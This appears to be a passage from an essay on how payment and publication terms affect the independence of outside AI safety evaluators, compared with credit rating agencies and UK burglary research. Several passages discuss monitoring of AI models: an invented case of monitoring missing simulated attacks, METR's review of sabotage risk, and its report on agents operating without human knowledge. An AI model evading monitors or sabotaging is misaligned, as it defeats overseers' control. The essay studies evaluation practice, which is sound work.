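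"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. An improvement in the bonds could not explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

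S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Jiang and colleagues could measure so small a change only because two agencies had graded the same bonds in the same way for years. Evaluators of AI models rarely produce comparable verdicts on the same model, so a bias of this size could go unnoticed.

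This study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of who pays, because S&P changed its source of income without anyone assigning it clients or rechecking its work. But nobody randomised the change, and the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974. The pattern across bonds makes a conflict of interest the most plausible explanation, but the comparison with Moody's cannot show which ratings were right.

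The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings, concluding that this gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having governments sponsor the ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage-backed investments at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is fair evidence that the ratings were not worthless, but an agency can rank every bond correctly and still grade them all too generously. An AI evaluator often has to judge whether a model is above or below a danger threshold, and a correct ranking doesn't help much with that.

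Investors can also want ratings that are too high. Some financial rules let an institution hold less capital against a highly rated bond, so an investor may prefer a bond that pays a high interest rate and still has a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors paid, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A change of payer may therefore replace one bias with another, depending on whether the new payer loses money when the verdict is wrong.

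### Who can punish an AI evaluator

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators get their funding mainly from philanthropy and frontier AI developers. The table compares these arrangements with proposed alternatives.

| Who pays | Who can punish a critical report, and how | Effect on the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated developer | The developer, by hiring someone else next time | V includes all future profit from that developer |
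| Donors, while developers supply free tokens | The developer, by ending access or tokens; donors, by funding someone else | V loses the fees but keeps the value of access and tokens |
| A fund that developers finance jointly | The fund's managers, by assigning no more work; developers, by cutting contributions or refusing access | d is small if the managers are independent and contributions are compulsory |
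| A government | Ministers or legislators, by cutting the budget; the developer, by refusing access where it is voluntary | d depends on whether the government wants a favourable result |
| An insurer | The insurer, by using another evaluator; the developer, by switching to an insurer with a more lenient one | C is high if the insurer loses money on a soft report and can trace the loss to it |
| Investors or customers | The payers, by buying their evaluations elsewhere | d is large if the payers profit from a favourable verdict |

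In most of these arrangements, the developer does not pay the evaluator but can still punish it. Changing who pays has the greatest effect when the developer also can no longer choose the evaluator or withhold access.

### Taking the developer's money

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. Compensation can be direct payment, credits towards the cost of using its models, or both. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results.

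That promise is useful because it stops the fee from depending on the verdict. Without it, the developer in the invented example could refuse to pay a $500,000 fee after reading a critical report, and being critical would cost the evaluator $1.3 million instead of $800,000. The credit rating agencies accepted a similar rule in a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. But neither rule prevents the $800,000 loss, because the client can still take its next contract elsewhere.

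Readers may also find it hard to learn how large a fee was. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the terms of the agreement are confidential, so an evaluator bound by that clause would presumably need OpenAI's permission to disclose its fee. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory, and a developer could start by exempting payment terms from confidentiality.

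Apollo Research takes payment on principle. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks clients to pay fair market value for its work, at least until the field has matured enough for other mechanisms to become promising. It has four rules on conflicts of interest:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
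- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation out of that organisation's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would result in a misrepresentation of its research.

The second rule addresses a well-known problem from financial auditing. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Apollo's rule would stop a developer from rewarding a mild report with an unrelated grant.

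None of the four rules limits how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo's staff at about 15 to 20, and an organisation of that size could find it hard to replace a large client. A company that audits hundreds of businesses can afford to lose one, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Even an evaluator that earned its income equally from four of them would risk a quarter of it with each critical report. It could lose more if the report led the other three to hire a more lenient evaluator.

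The small size of the field is a strong practical argument for fees. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Evaluators compete for staff with the developers, who pay very well. Without fees, only organisations with donors or public money could take part, and developers would have less choice of expertise. Koivula and Tlaie, who want to end direct payment by developers, agree that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field.

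Low fees are also dangerous, as the Gujarat auditors showed when they charged less than the measurements cost. An evaluator that charges nothing can still be thorough if it has plenty of donations, but if it has little money it will run fewer tests and ask fewer follow-up questions, so it may find fewer problems.

Koivula and Tlaie mainly object that many evaluators are small and easily come to depend on a developer's payments. They add that an evaluator's staff may hold shares in a former employer or hope for a job at a company they evaluate. Apollo's third rule covers the shares, but none of its four rules covers the hope of a job.

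The inequality suggests that fees are most defensible for tests that another team can repeat, such as measuring how often a model completes a set of cyberattacks. If another team gets access to the model, it has a reasonable chance of discovering a lenient result. Fees are harder to defend when the developer is paying for a judgement, based on confidential evidence, about whether its model is safe enough. Very few people could detect a lenient judgement, and a favourable one is worth much more to the company than a favourable test result.

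### Other people's money

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. Four such contributors would provide $40 million to $200 million.

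An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications, move evaluators to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. This proposal has more in common with the new system in Gujarat than any current arrangement in AI does. It lacks Gujarat's random assignment and repeat measurements, but the fund could easily add both.

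The plan is weaker if contributions are voluntary. If four companies each provide a quarter of the money, one that resents a report can leave and cut the budget by 25 per cent. The fund's managers would know this when they next chose an evaluator for that company. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should start the fund and bring in the first contributors. This would be quick, but it would give developers a say in the fund's rules. A compulsory levy would be safer, because a company could not stop paying after a critical report.

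Governments already pay for some evaluations of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has far less. The LSE survey found that reports were more favourable when government helped set the questions, but those departments were commissioning studies of their own policies. A government that pays for tests of a private company's model has less to lose from a bad result. It may still want the company to invest in the country or supply its armed forces, which could give officials a reason to prefer a mild report.

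An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know how large they are likely to be. Brundage and colleagues therefore see insurers as natural parties to commission audits, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest lower premiums for companies that undergo credible evaluations. This incentive works well for ordinary losses, such as customers' claims over faulty software, but it doesn't extend to harms the insurer wouldn't have to pay for.

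Suppose a policy pays out at most $500 million, and a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm in a year (these figures are invented). The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $500,000, so the insurer would not spend much looking for that danger. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the global scale of some AI risks makes them hard to insure, and call for stronger liability laws. Liability would help less with a disaster that cost more than the developer and its insurer could pay.

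**Investors and customers.** Business customers want to know whether a product will fail when they use it, so they may be well suited to fund reliability tests. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether the product helps criminals attack others. Shareholders in a developer can lose money when a critical report appears, which gives them a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator, much as some bond investors preferred generous ratings.

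Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these payment models yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. That evidence is limited overall, but stronger for some features than for others. The Gujarat experiment provides good evidence for a package that combines random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee paid from a pool and repeat measurements. There is no comparable test of insurers or customers as payers.

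### Refusing the developer's money

METR, which is funded mainly by donations and does not charge for its evaluations, has gone further than Apollo in avoiding financial dependence. According to METR's *Why donate?*, having a wide range of donors helps keep its evaluations independent. The donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

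In an earlier appeal for funds, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs. This removes a possible conflict of interest, because an employee with shares in a developer has a financial interest in that developer's reputation.

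In the same appeal, METR said that its fundraising limited its hiring because it had to compete with developers for staff. Paying them has since become much easier. METR's *Updates* list commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. One organisation can therefore grow quickly without developers' money, at least while donors are enthusiastic. A dozen others might not be able to do the same, particularly if they study less dramatic risks.

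Donors can also bias an evaluator. People who give money because they fear advanced AI may find alarming reports more persuasive than reassuring ones, and an evaluator could worry about disappointing them. METR seems able to resist this pressure, since its published verdicts have repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the current risk was low. Having many donors also helps, because losing any one of them would do little damage.

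METR still accepts free tokens from developers, and calls the amount significant. In the cyber tests described earlier, a single attempt could use 100 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that attempt would cost $1,000, and 40 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $4 million. Losing free tokens would therefore matter to an evaluator running tests of that size.

METR disclosed in its appeal that several developers gave it continuing free access for general research, which is not tied to a particular evaluation. If a developer gave Apollo the same benefit in cash, it would resemble the miscellaneous grants that Apollo's second rule forbids. Free tokens are easier to justify than cash because METR can use them only to run models, not to pay its staff. An evaluator should still publish their approximate value, and could request them only for specific evaluations.

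**Access and goodwill.** With $71 million in commitments, METR could buy many of the tokens it needs for models already on sale, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a developer's incident logs. Anyone can download the DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR evaluated without company involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of new OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships.

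An evaluator that refuses fees removes the profit from V in the inequality, but V still includes the value of being invited back. That value may be large for an organisation whose purpose is to study the most advanced models. METR has disclosed that its need for good working relationships affected its Frontier Risk Report, although no company paid for that report. A company can also put pressure on an unpaid evaluator more easily than on a paid one, because it has no contract to cancel and can offer less access next time.

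An unpaid evaluator may still be the better choice for judging safety. METR does not have to lay off staff if a developer stops inviting it, and it can spend its money on questions no developer would pay it to ask. But refusing payment did not give METR control over its own publications. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account of the results before METR could publish it.

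## Who decides what is published

An agreement can give a commissioner four powers over a report: to check it for errors, to redact it, to approve it, and to delay or block its publication. OpenAI's right to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of the third. The word "review" can cover any of these powers, although they differ greatly in how much they let the commissioner hide from readers.

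### What each power can hide

Suppose an evaluator drafts a short finding about a developer's system for monitoring its model. The model completed 26 of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 9 of those 26, and the evaluator considers the monitoring inadequate.

In a factual check, the developer might reply that its logs show 8 missed attacks. The evaluator would look at the logs and decide whether to correct the figure. This hides nothing from readers as long as the evaluator makes the decision. But the developer learns the findings early, so it has time to fix the fault and announce the fix before the public hears about the problem.

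If the developer can redact the report, it could remove the number of missed attacks on the grounds that the figure might help a criminal. Readers would still learn that the monitoring was inadequate, but not whether it missed 9 attacks or 25. They can allow for the missing figure if the evaluator marks the redaction; otherwise, they will probably assume that the evaluator had no figure to give.

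A developer's right to approve a report covers the verdict too. The developer could withhold approval until the evaluator changed "inadequate" to "could be improved", and readers would not know about the change.

Delaying a report hides its findings when people most need them. If the report comes out four months after the model goes on sale, most customers have already decided whether to use the model. If the report never comes out, they may not know that anyone evaluated the model. A commissioner that has a right of approval and no deadline can delay a report by not replying.

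### The burglary reports

From 1999 to 2002, Tim Hope, a criminologist at Keele University, led one of three research consortia that evaluated the Reducing Burglary Initiative for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The initiative funded local crime prevention projects, and Hope's consortium received about £1.2 million to study some of them. In *Critical thinking about the uses of research*, Hope and Walters accuse the department of manipulating research for political ends. Most of the detail comes from Hope, who was a party to the dispute, but he also quotes internal Home Office emails he obtained under data protection law.

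In 2003 the department sent Hope a draft of *Findings 204*, a short paper that combined burglary figures from all three consortia. Hope replied in May that he had considerable doubts about the method, asked the department not to publish the paper in that form, and warned that he would disown it if anyone asked him publicly. The department published it that summer. The press release was headlined "Groundbreaking projects crack burglary" and reported a speech by a minister, Hazel Blears, who claimed a "tremendous impact on burglary rates". The Australian Institute of Criminology puts the net fall in the target areas at 7 per cent, which is useful but not tremendous. Hope disowned the paper at a criminology conference. He later called it less a case of "what works" than of "pretend it works", according to Times Higher Education's *Why bad news is no news and crime is big business*.

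The Home Office had compared the change in burglary in each target area with the change in the rest of the local police area. Hope's team instead modelled the trend in each area over time and estimated how much of the change the project had caused. In *Things can only get better*, Hope gives figures for two of the projects.

| | Project A3 | Project C7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in burglary in the target area | −47% | +14% |
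| Change in the rest of the police area | −25% | +5% |
| Difference between the two | −22 points | +9 points |
| Hope's estimate of the project's own effect | −37% | +39% |

The department's comparison gave a more favourable result than Hope's model for Project C7 but a less favourable one for Project A3, so these two cases do not prove that its method made the initiative look better. Hope says that the department's method produced much more favourable findings overall. One plausible reason is regression to the mean. An area with unusually high burglary one year will tend to have less the next, with or without a project. If officials chose target areas because burglary there was unusually high, comparing them with the rest of the police area would not remove this effect, because the rest was not chosen that way.

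Hope's own figure for C7 also deserves some doubt. The project mainly made individual homes more secure, and it is hard to see how that could have raised burglary by two-fifths, so part of the estimate may be an error in the model.

The department's choice of which results to publicise is easier to judge. It wrote up A3 as an example for practitioners and named the place, Stoneferry in Hull. According to Hope, it never commented publicly on C7. In Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked for the results in the London borough of Wandsworth. Blears replied that a report on how the initiative had worked would come out in the autumn instead of the summer and would not identify individual projects. Residents could therefore read about the success in Hull but not find out from that report whether their own project had worked.

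Hope's consortium had also submitted three reports on special topics in 2002. The department's reviewer found it "very difficult to find any criticisms" of the one on methods. The department declined to publish it, saying that it would not interest policymakers or practitioners and that there was less money for publications, but allowed the researchers to look for another publisher. It decided to summarise the other two in its own publications but, by Hope's account, never did. The contract gave the department the first option to publish them, and the department never released the researchers from that clause. Since it had not formally refused to publish these two, the researchers had no decision to challenge or publicise.

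The consortium's main report came out in 2004. The Home Office called it *Strategic Development Projects in the Yorkshire and the Humber, East Midlands and East Regions*, a title that mentions neither burglary nor an evaluation. Hope thought this was quite a good way to hide bad news from search engines. Another consortium's results on the same initiative appeared under a title that anyone looking for them would recognise, Hirschfield's *The impact of the Reducing Burglary Initiative in the north of England*. An uninformative title may be an accident, but it can make a published report almost as hard to find as an unpublished one.

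In an email that Hope obtained, an official mentioned having to make sense of more than 80 reports from the wider crime reduction programme. Hope knew of nobody outside government who could say how many of them had been published. Suppose that 80 projects had no effect. By chance, about 40 would do better than their comparison areas, and a department that published only those 40 reports would appear to have a very successful programme. There is no evidence that the Home Office selected reports in this way, but outsiders could not check without a list of all the reports. The LSE survey found many of its researchers through reports available online, so it too could easily have missed reports that departments withheld.

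### What the Home Office replied

Hope gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2006. Paul Wiles, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, told the same inquiry how the department decided what to publish. Outside experts reviewed each report, and then Wiles decided whether to publish it. If he thought a report was not good enough, outside researchers were free to try to publish it elsewhere.

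The Science and Technology Committee was "not convinced" that the existing way of commissioning research made the research independent. It urged the government's chief scientific adviser to investigate allegations of malpractice in the commissioning, publication and use of research, and said it expected the results to be public. In its reply, which appears in the Committee's *First Special Report*, the government agreed that credible allegations should be investigated and that publication was generally desirable, subject to confidentiality. It added that research must be impartial and objective, but that this does not always require outside researchers.

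The department rejected the accusations. *Crime statistics 'were distorted by politics'* (Verkaik, 2006) quotes a spokesman who said that the department commissioned leading scholars through competitive tendering and sent their work to independent reviewers. Another spokesperson told Community Care that the department did not recognise the findings of Hope and Walters, and that its research met "the highest scientific standards". In private, officials wrote that many of the 80 reports were methodologically weak and had needed a lot of work before the department could publish them. They also called Hope's statistical method non-standard and said that outside advisers considered it weaker.

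Hope answers that analysing trends over time is a well-established way to evaluate a program, and that he first learned of the outside advice from the emails. It is hard to say who had the better method without seeing that advice. Hope's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because a department that thinks an evaluator's method is weak should tell the evaluator and let them reply, particularly when it publishes a rival analysis of the same data.

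The Home Office did not use every power it might have had. When Hope sent it a draft of a journal article criticising *Findings 204*, officials did not object to publication and even suggested a better way to present one of the tables. But the article appeared in 2004, months after the minister's claim had reached the press. The freedom to publish elsewhere protected the academic record fairly well but did much less to correct the impression left by the press release.

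Delay can also affect research that nobody has criticised. In 2006 a new Home Secretary, John Reid, paused the Home Office's research publications. The department said he wanted to consider how to handle them in future, while critics suspected that he was burying bad news. Either way, researchers with finished reports had to wait for a decision unrelated to the quality of their work.

### A report without a veto

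METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 under terms that gave the companies involved no right of approval. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could have started operating without human knowledge or permission in February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report from the material it was allowed to disclose.

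METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask for approval. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. The companies could therefore check the facts and redact material, but could not stop the report or change its conclusions. METR rightly calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

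Each company could also leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore read METR's private report about it before deciding whether to stay. It could also leave during negotiations over redactions, which weakened METR's bargaining position.

A silent exit is less powerful than a veto, because a company that leaves can withhold its own information but can't prevent METR from writing about the others or about models that anyone can use. For readers interested in that company, though, the effect is much the same. Silent exits can also distort the overall picture. Suppose six companies join such an exercise and two leave after reading alarming private reports. The public report would then cover only the four companies with moderate results, and readers would not learn from it that two had left. There is no sign that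 this happened in 2026, but readers would not know if it had.

The report includes a statement from METR that there was no further redacted information "important to our conclusions", except where the report notes otherwise. This statement is valuable because METR saw the material before the companies removed it. Without the statement, readers could not rule out that a company had removed information that would have reversed METR's conclusions.

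The statement does not rule out that the companies removed a lot. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where.

Information can also matter to someone else without affecting METR's conclusions. METR was assessing risk across the industry. An insurer deciding whether to cover one company would want to know about a weakness in that company's monitoring, even if the weakness made no difference to the industry-wide assessment.

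The statement also covers only redactions, not facts that a company never gave METR or claims that METR decided not to make. METR held back some unflattering claims and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Those comparisons would have been useful to customers and regulators, and would have let the public credit the most careful company and blame the least careful one. METR might not have persuaded all four companies to take part in a ranking, so it faced a trade-off, but the redaction statement doesn't show how much it gave up.

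METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, mostly in a footnote to its summary. Without that disclosure, few readers would have guessed that a report could leave out so much even when companies had no veto over it.

### Two versions of one review

Anthropic could veto publication of the two reviews METR did for it in the spring, but METR could tell the public throughout that it was working on them.

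METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on harmful aims of its own. Anthropic shared a draft of its report on 11 February. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic delivered a revised report on 3 March. The next day METR submitted two reviews for Anthropic's approval, one for each version of the report.

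METR published both reviews and listed the differences. The updated review omits two significant objections, six minor ones and one that METR and Anthropic had already resolved privately. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic did not say clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, but removed this objection after Anthropic revised the report. A reader who saw only the updated review would not know that the original report had this weakness, so METR (2026) recommends the original review.

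METR (2026) gave the same advice in May about its review of Anthropic's claims on automated research. It also promised a further review if Anthropic's public report contained changes that affected METR's opinions, so Anthropic could not alter the text late and still rely on an endorsement of the earlier version.

During a factual check, a developer may correct every weak passage before the public sees the criticism. Readers then get a better report but learn nothing about how careful the developer's original work was. Publishing the versions from before and after the corrections lets readers judge the original work and check whether an objection disappeared because the developer improved its evidence or because the evaluator changed its mind.

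The comparison does not show everything, because the "original" March review had already been through Anthropic's approval process. METR reports that the only redaction in that process was to rephrase one minor point so that it revealed less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from the previous model's. Readers cannot verify this, nor can they read the private correspondence, in which Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and persuaded METR to downgrade or drop some objections.

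There is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to remove embarrassing details, although neither review rejected Anthropic's main conclusion. METR disclosed that Anthropic had admitted to methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. The problems probably made the model look more capable than it was, so the correction was slightly reassuring about the model. But METR wrote in the review that the correction also made it more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also disclosed that an automated check of the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Both facts came from private correspondence, and Anthropic let METR publish them.

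In March, METR also judged the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its own public report. It thought that revealing them would have disadvantaged Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it found a small fault in how Anthropic had labelled the redactions. Anthropic had said that four of them protected intellectual property, but one of those passages contained none and was merely commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little disadvantage to itself. Without this kind of check, readers cannot test a company's label for a redaction. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed only in private correspondence.

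METR said in March that it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's publications, so the two spring reviews may be the last in which it could block publication.

### OpenAI's right of approval

OpenAI says it reviews and approves what outside assessors publish, to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it published in November 2025 give it more power than those purposes require. An assessor must submit any publication for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing". The excerpts do not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal or set a deadline for its answer. Other parts of the contracts might do so, since OpenAI described the excerpts as illustrative.

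The definition of confidential information is also broad. It covers unreleased models and their outputs, including any work the assessor produced with them. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on when the assessor wants to publish, so some results stop being confidential on this ground once the model goes on sale. But the definition also includes individual versions of a model, and assessors often test early versions, or versions without safeguards, that OpenAI never releases. Results from those tests can reveal the most about what a model can do, and they remain confidential after the launch.

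Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, the developer will usually have replaced the audited model.

If OpenAI blocked a report, the assessor might also be unable to say so, because the excerpted clauses make both the terms of the agreement and the assessor's own work confidential. Readers would then have no reason to suspect that a report was missing.

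OpenAI has approved critical and technical work under such terms. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published assessments of its models after its review. OpenAI also handled outside criticism well when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It asked assessors to examine how it had estimated the worst harm that criminals could do by retraining the model, then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can judge those reasons for themselves, but only because OpenAI chose to publish them, which the excerpts would not have required.

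In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, asked developers how freely outside evaluators could publish their findings. The available answers, from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, are the only other descriptions companies have given of their publication terms.

OpenAI answered that evaluators need its approval to publish results from testing before release, but not results from testing the released model on their own. This matches the contract excerpts. OpenAI also said that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, though it shows evaluators any summary of their work beforehand. An evaluator can therefore object to a misleading summary but can't necessarily publish a correction, because the supporting results may still be confidential.

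xAI said that it had not commissioned any outside testing for dangerous capabilities before release, so it had no publication terms to describe. Zhipu AI ticked four different arrangements. In one, evaluators may publish without approval after release, and in another Zhipu promises to reproduce an independent report without redactions. It also ticked publication after company review, with possible redactions. Different evaluators could have had different terms, and the survey allowed for that. But Zhipu declined to name any evaluator and wrote that it intended to share its model with some, which sounds more like a plan than a record of what had happened. Readers cannot check the answer by asking the evaluators, because they do not know who they are.

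### FrontierMath and the missing funder

A commissioner can also hide that it commissioned the work. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, introduced FrontierMath, which tests AI models on very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped to write the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on the test.

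Most people learned what that support involved only in January 2025, after someone complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about it. OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

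There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement or that anyone altered a score. But readers of the December announcement needed to know that the company reporting the result had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Some would have trusted the score anyway, and others would have waited for Epoch to run its own test. The mathematicians also lost the chance to decline, and some might not have wanted to write problems for OpenAI.

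Epoch responded by publishing an account of OpenAI's funding, ownership and access. It promised to tell contributors about these matters more clearly from the start of future projects. It also arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI, so it could check whether a model did unusually well on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

A set of 50 problems with withheld solutions can detect a large advantage from having the other solutions, but not a small one. Suppose a model scores 25 per cent on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If having the solutions made no difference and the two sets were equally difficult, the model would solve between 7 and 18 of those 50 about 95 per cent of the time. If it could really solve only 15 per cent of such problems, it would solve 7 or 8 on average, still within that range. Withholding some solutions is a good safeguard against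 serious cheating, but disclosing the funder is just as necessary.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who sees the draft | Who can remove what | Are removals marked? | Is the funding stated? | Would a withdrawal become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office burglary evaluations | The department and reviewers it selects | The department decides what it publishes; researchers may try elsewhere if it releases the report | No public list of unpublished reports | Yes, the department paid | Not unless the researchers announce it |
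| Frontier Risk Report | The four companies, a week before publication | Each company, its own non-public information | Only if METR considers them highly relevant to its conclusions | METR states that it takes no payment, but it accepts free tokens | No |
| METR's March and May reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic, sensitive details or the whole review | METR disclosed the one redaction in March | As above | Probably, because METR could say that a review was under way |
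| OpenAI's contract excerpts | OpenAI | OpenAI, anything, by withholding approval | The excerpts do not require it | OpenAI says that it offers payment, but the contract terms are confidential | The excerpts give the assessor no right to announce it |
| FrontierMath, original terms | Not known, but OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions | OpenAI, any mention of the partnership until about the launch of o3 | No | Not at first | Not known |

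None of these arrangements is best in every column, but an evaluator could in principle combine the better terms of each, such as the Frontier Risk Report's lack of a veto and METR's right to announce the spring reviews.

Companies are hard to persuade to let an evaluator publicize their withdrawal, because this makes joining riskier, especially in a pilot with untested methods. If a company left because its staff were too busy or because it thought the evaluator was careless with secrets, outsiders would probably still suspect a bad result. An evaluator could publish only the number of companies that had left, but there are so few frontier developers that readers would soon guess the names.

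Marking redactions should be much easier to accept. A developer with a good reason to remove a number can still protect it if readers know it is missing. The location of a mark can occasionally reveal something, for example if it appears in a section about one particular weakness. In those cases the evaluator can disclose how many removals were made and the general reasons for them, without saying where they were.

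## Professional safeguards and how well they work

AI evaluators have mostly negotiated over vetoes and redactions one contract at a time. Program evaluators once did the same, but over several decades their professional associations, and some of the governments and banks that hire them, wrote common rules that an evaluator under pressure can cite. There is little evidence that these rules reduce the pressure, and nobody enforces most of them.

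### Codes for evaluators

The American Evaluation Association's Guiding Principles call on individual evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest before accepting a job, disclose who requested and paid for the study, and "accurately and transparently represent evaluation procedures, data, and findings". If a commissioner insists on something likely to produce misleading conclusions, the evaluator should explain the problem, consult colleagues and "decline the evaluation when necessary".

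The Program Evaluation Standards, maintained by a joint committee of North American professional associations, describe a good evaluation rather than a good evaluator. Under the standards, the parties should negotiate agreements that "make obligations explicit", deal openly with real or apparent conflicts of interest, and encourage outsiders to review the evaluation. The standards are partly for the people who commission evaluations, so an evaluator can cite them as obligations both sides should follow.

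A code makes it easier for an evaluator to refuse a request, because the refusal can be presented as a professional duty rather than stubbornness. But it doesn't stop the commissioner from giving the next contract to someone else. The American Evaluation Association (AEA) does not license evaluators, so someone who breaks its principles can keep working, and a commissioner who has never joined has no obligations to the association.

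### When the evaluator should give way

Both codes forbid misrepresentation, but it is often unclear whether a requested change counts as misrepresentation. Some evaluators regard any pressure to alter a report as an attack on their independence. Burt Perrin disagrees in *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports*, where he objects only to requests to distort or misrepresent findings and conclusions.

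A commissioner may correct an evaluator's facts, and sometimes it may also justifiably ask for a different verdict. In the earlier example, the evaluator called a monitoring system inadequate because it missed 9 of 26 successful attacks. Suppose the developer replies that the evaluator overlooked a second system, and provides logs in which that system caught 7 of the 9. If the logs are accurate, the two systems together missed only 2 attacks, and the evaluator should probably change the verdict, even though the developer asked for the change. If the developer says only that "inadequate" will alarm customers, it has given no reason to think the verdict is wrong.

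When a developer requests a change, the evaluator can ask whether it would make the same change if a stranger with nothing at stake had sent the same argument. But the evaluator applies this test to itself, and one that wants to be hired again may find the developer's arguments more persuasive than a stranger's. If the evaluator publishes the important requests with its reply to each, readers can apply the test too.

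### Agreeing the terms first

A written protocol, agreed before work starts, sets out the questions and methods, who may comment on the draft, and who decides what it says. Fair terms are easier to agree on at this stage than after a bad result, because neither side knows the results yet and so can't tell which clauses will help it.

The protocol can also define in advance what a verdict means. In the monitoring example, the parties could agree that the evaluator will call the monitoring inadequate if it misses more than one successful attack in five. Missing 9 of 26 attacks is a rate of 35 per cent, so the evaluator would call the monitoring inadequate. If the developer then showed that the true number was 8, the rate would fall to 31 per cent and the verdict would stay the same. To change it, the developer would have to show that the monitoring missed no more than 5.

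An early agreement can also commit evaluators to a bad question. In the LSE survey, favourable reports were more common when government had helped to set the questions, and a protocol would have made those questions binding. Evaluators therefore need a way to change the plan when they learn something new. Under the AEA's principles, they should record any change, the reason for it and its likely effect on the results.

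### Publication rules and independent offices

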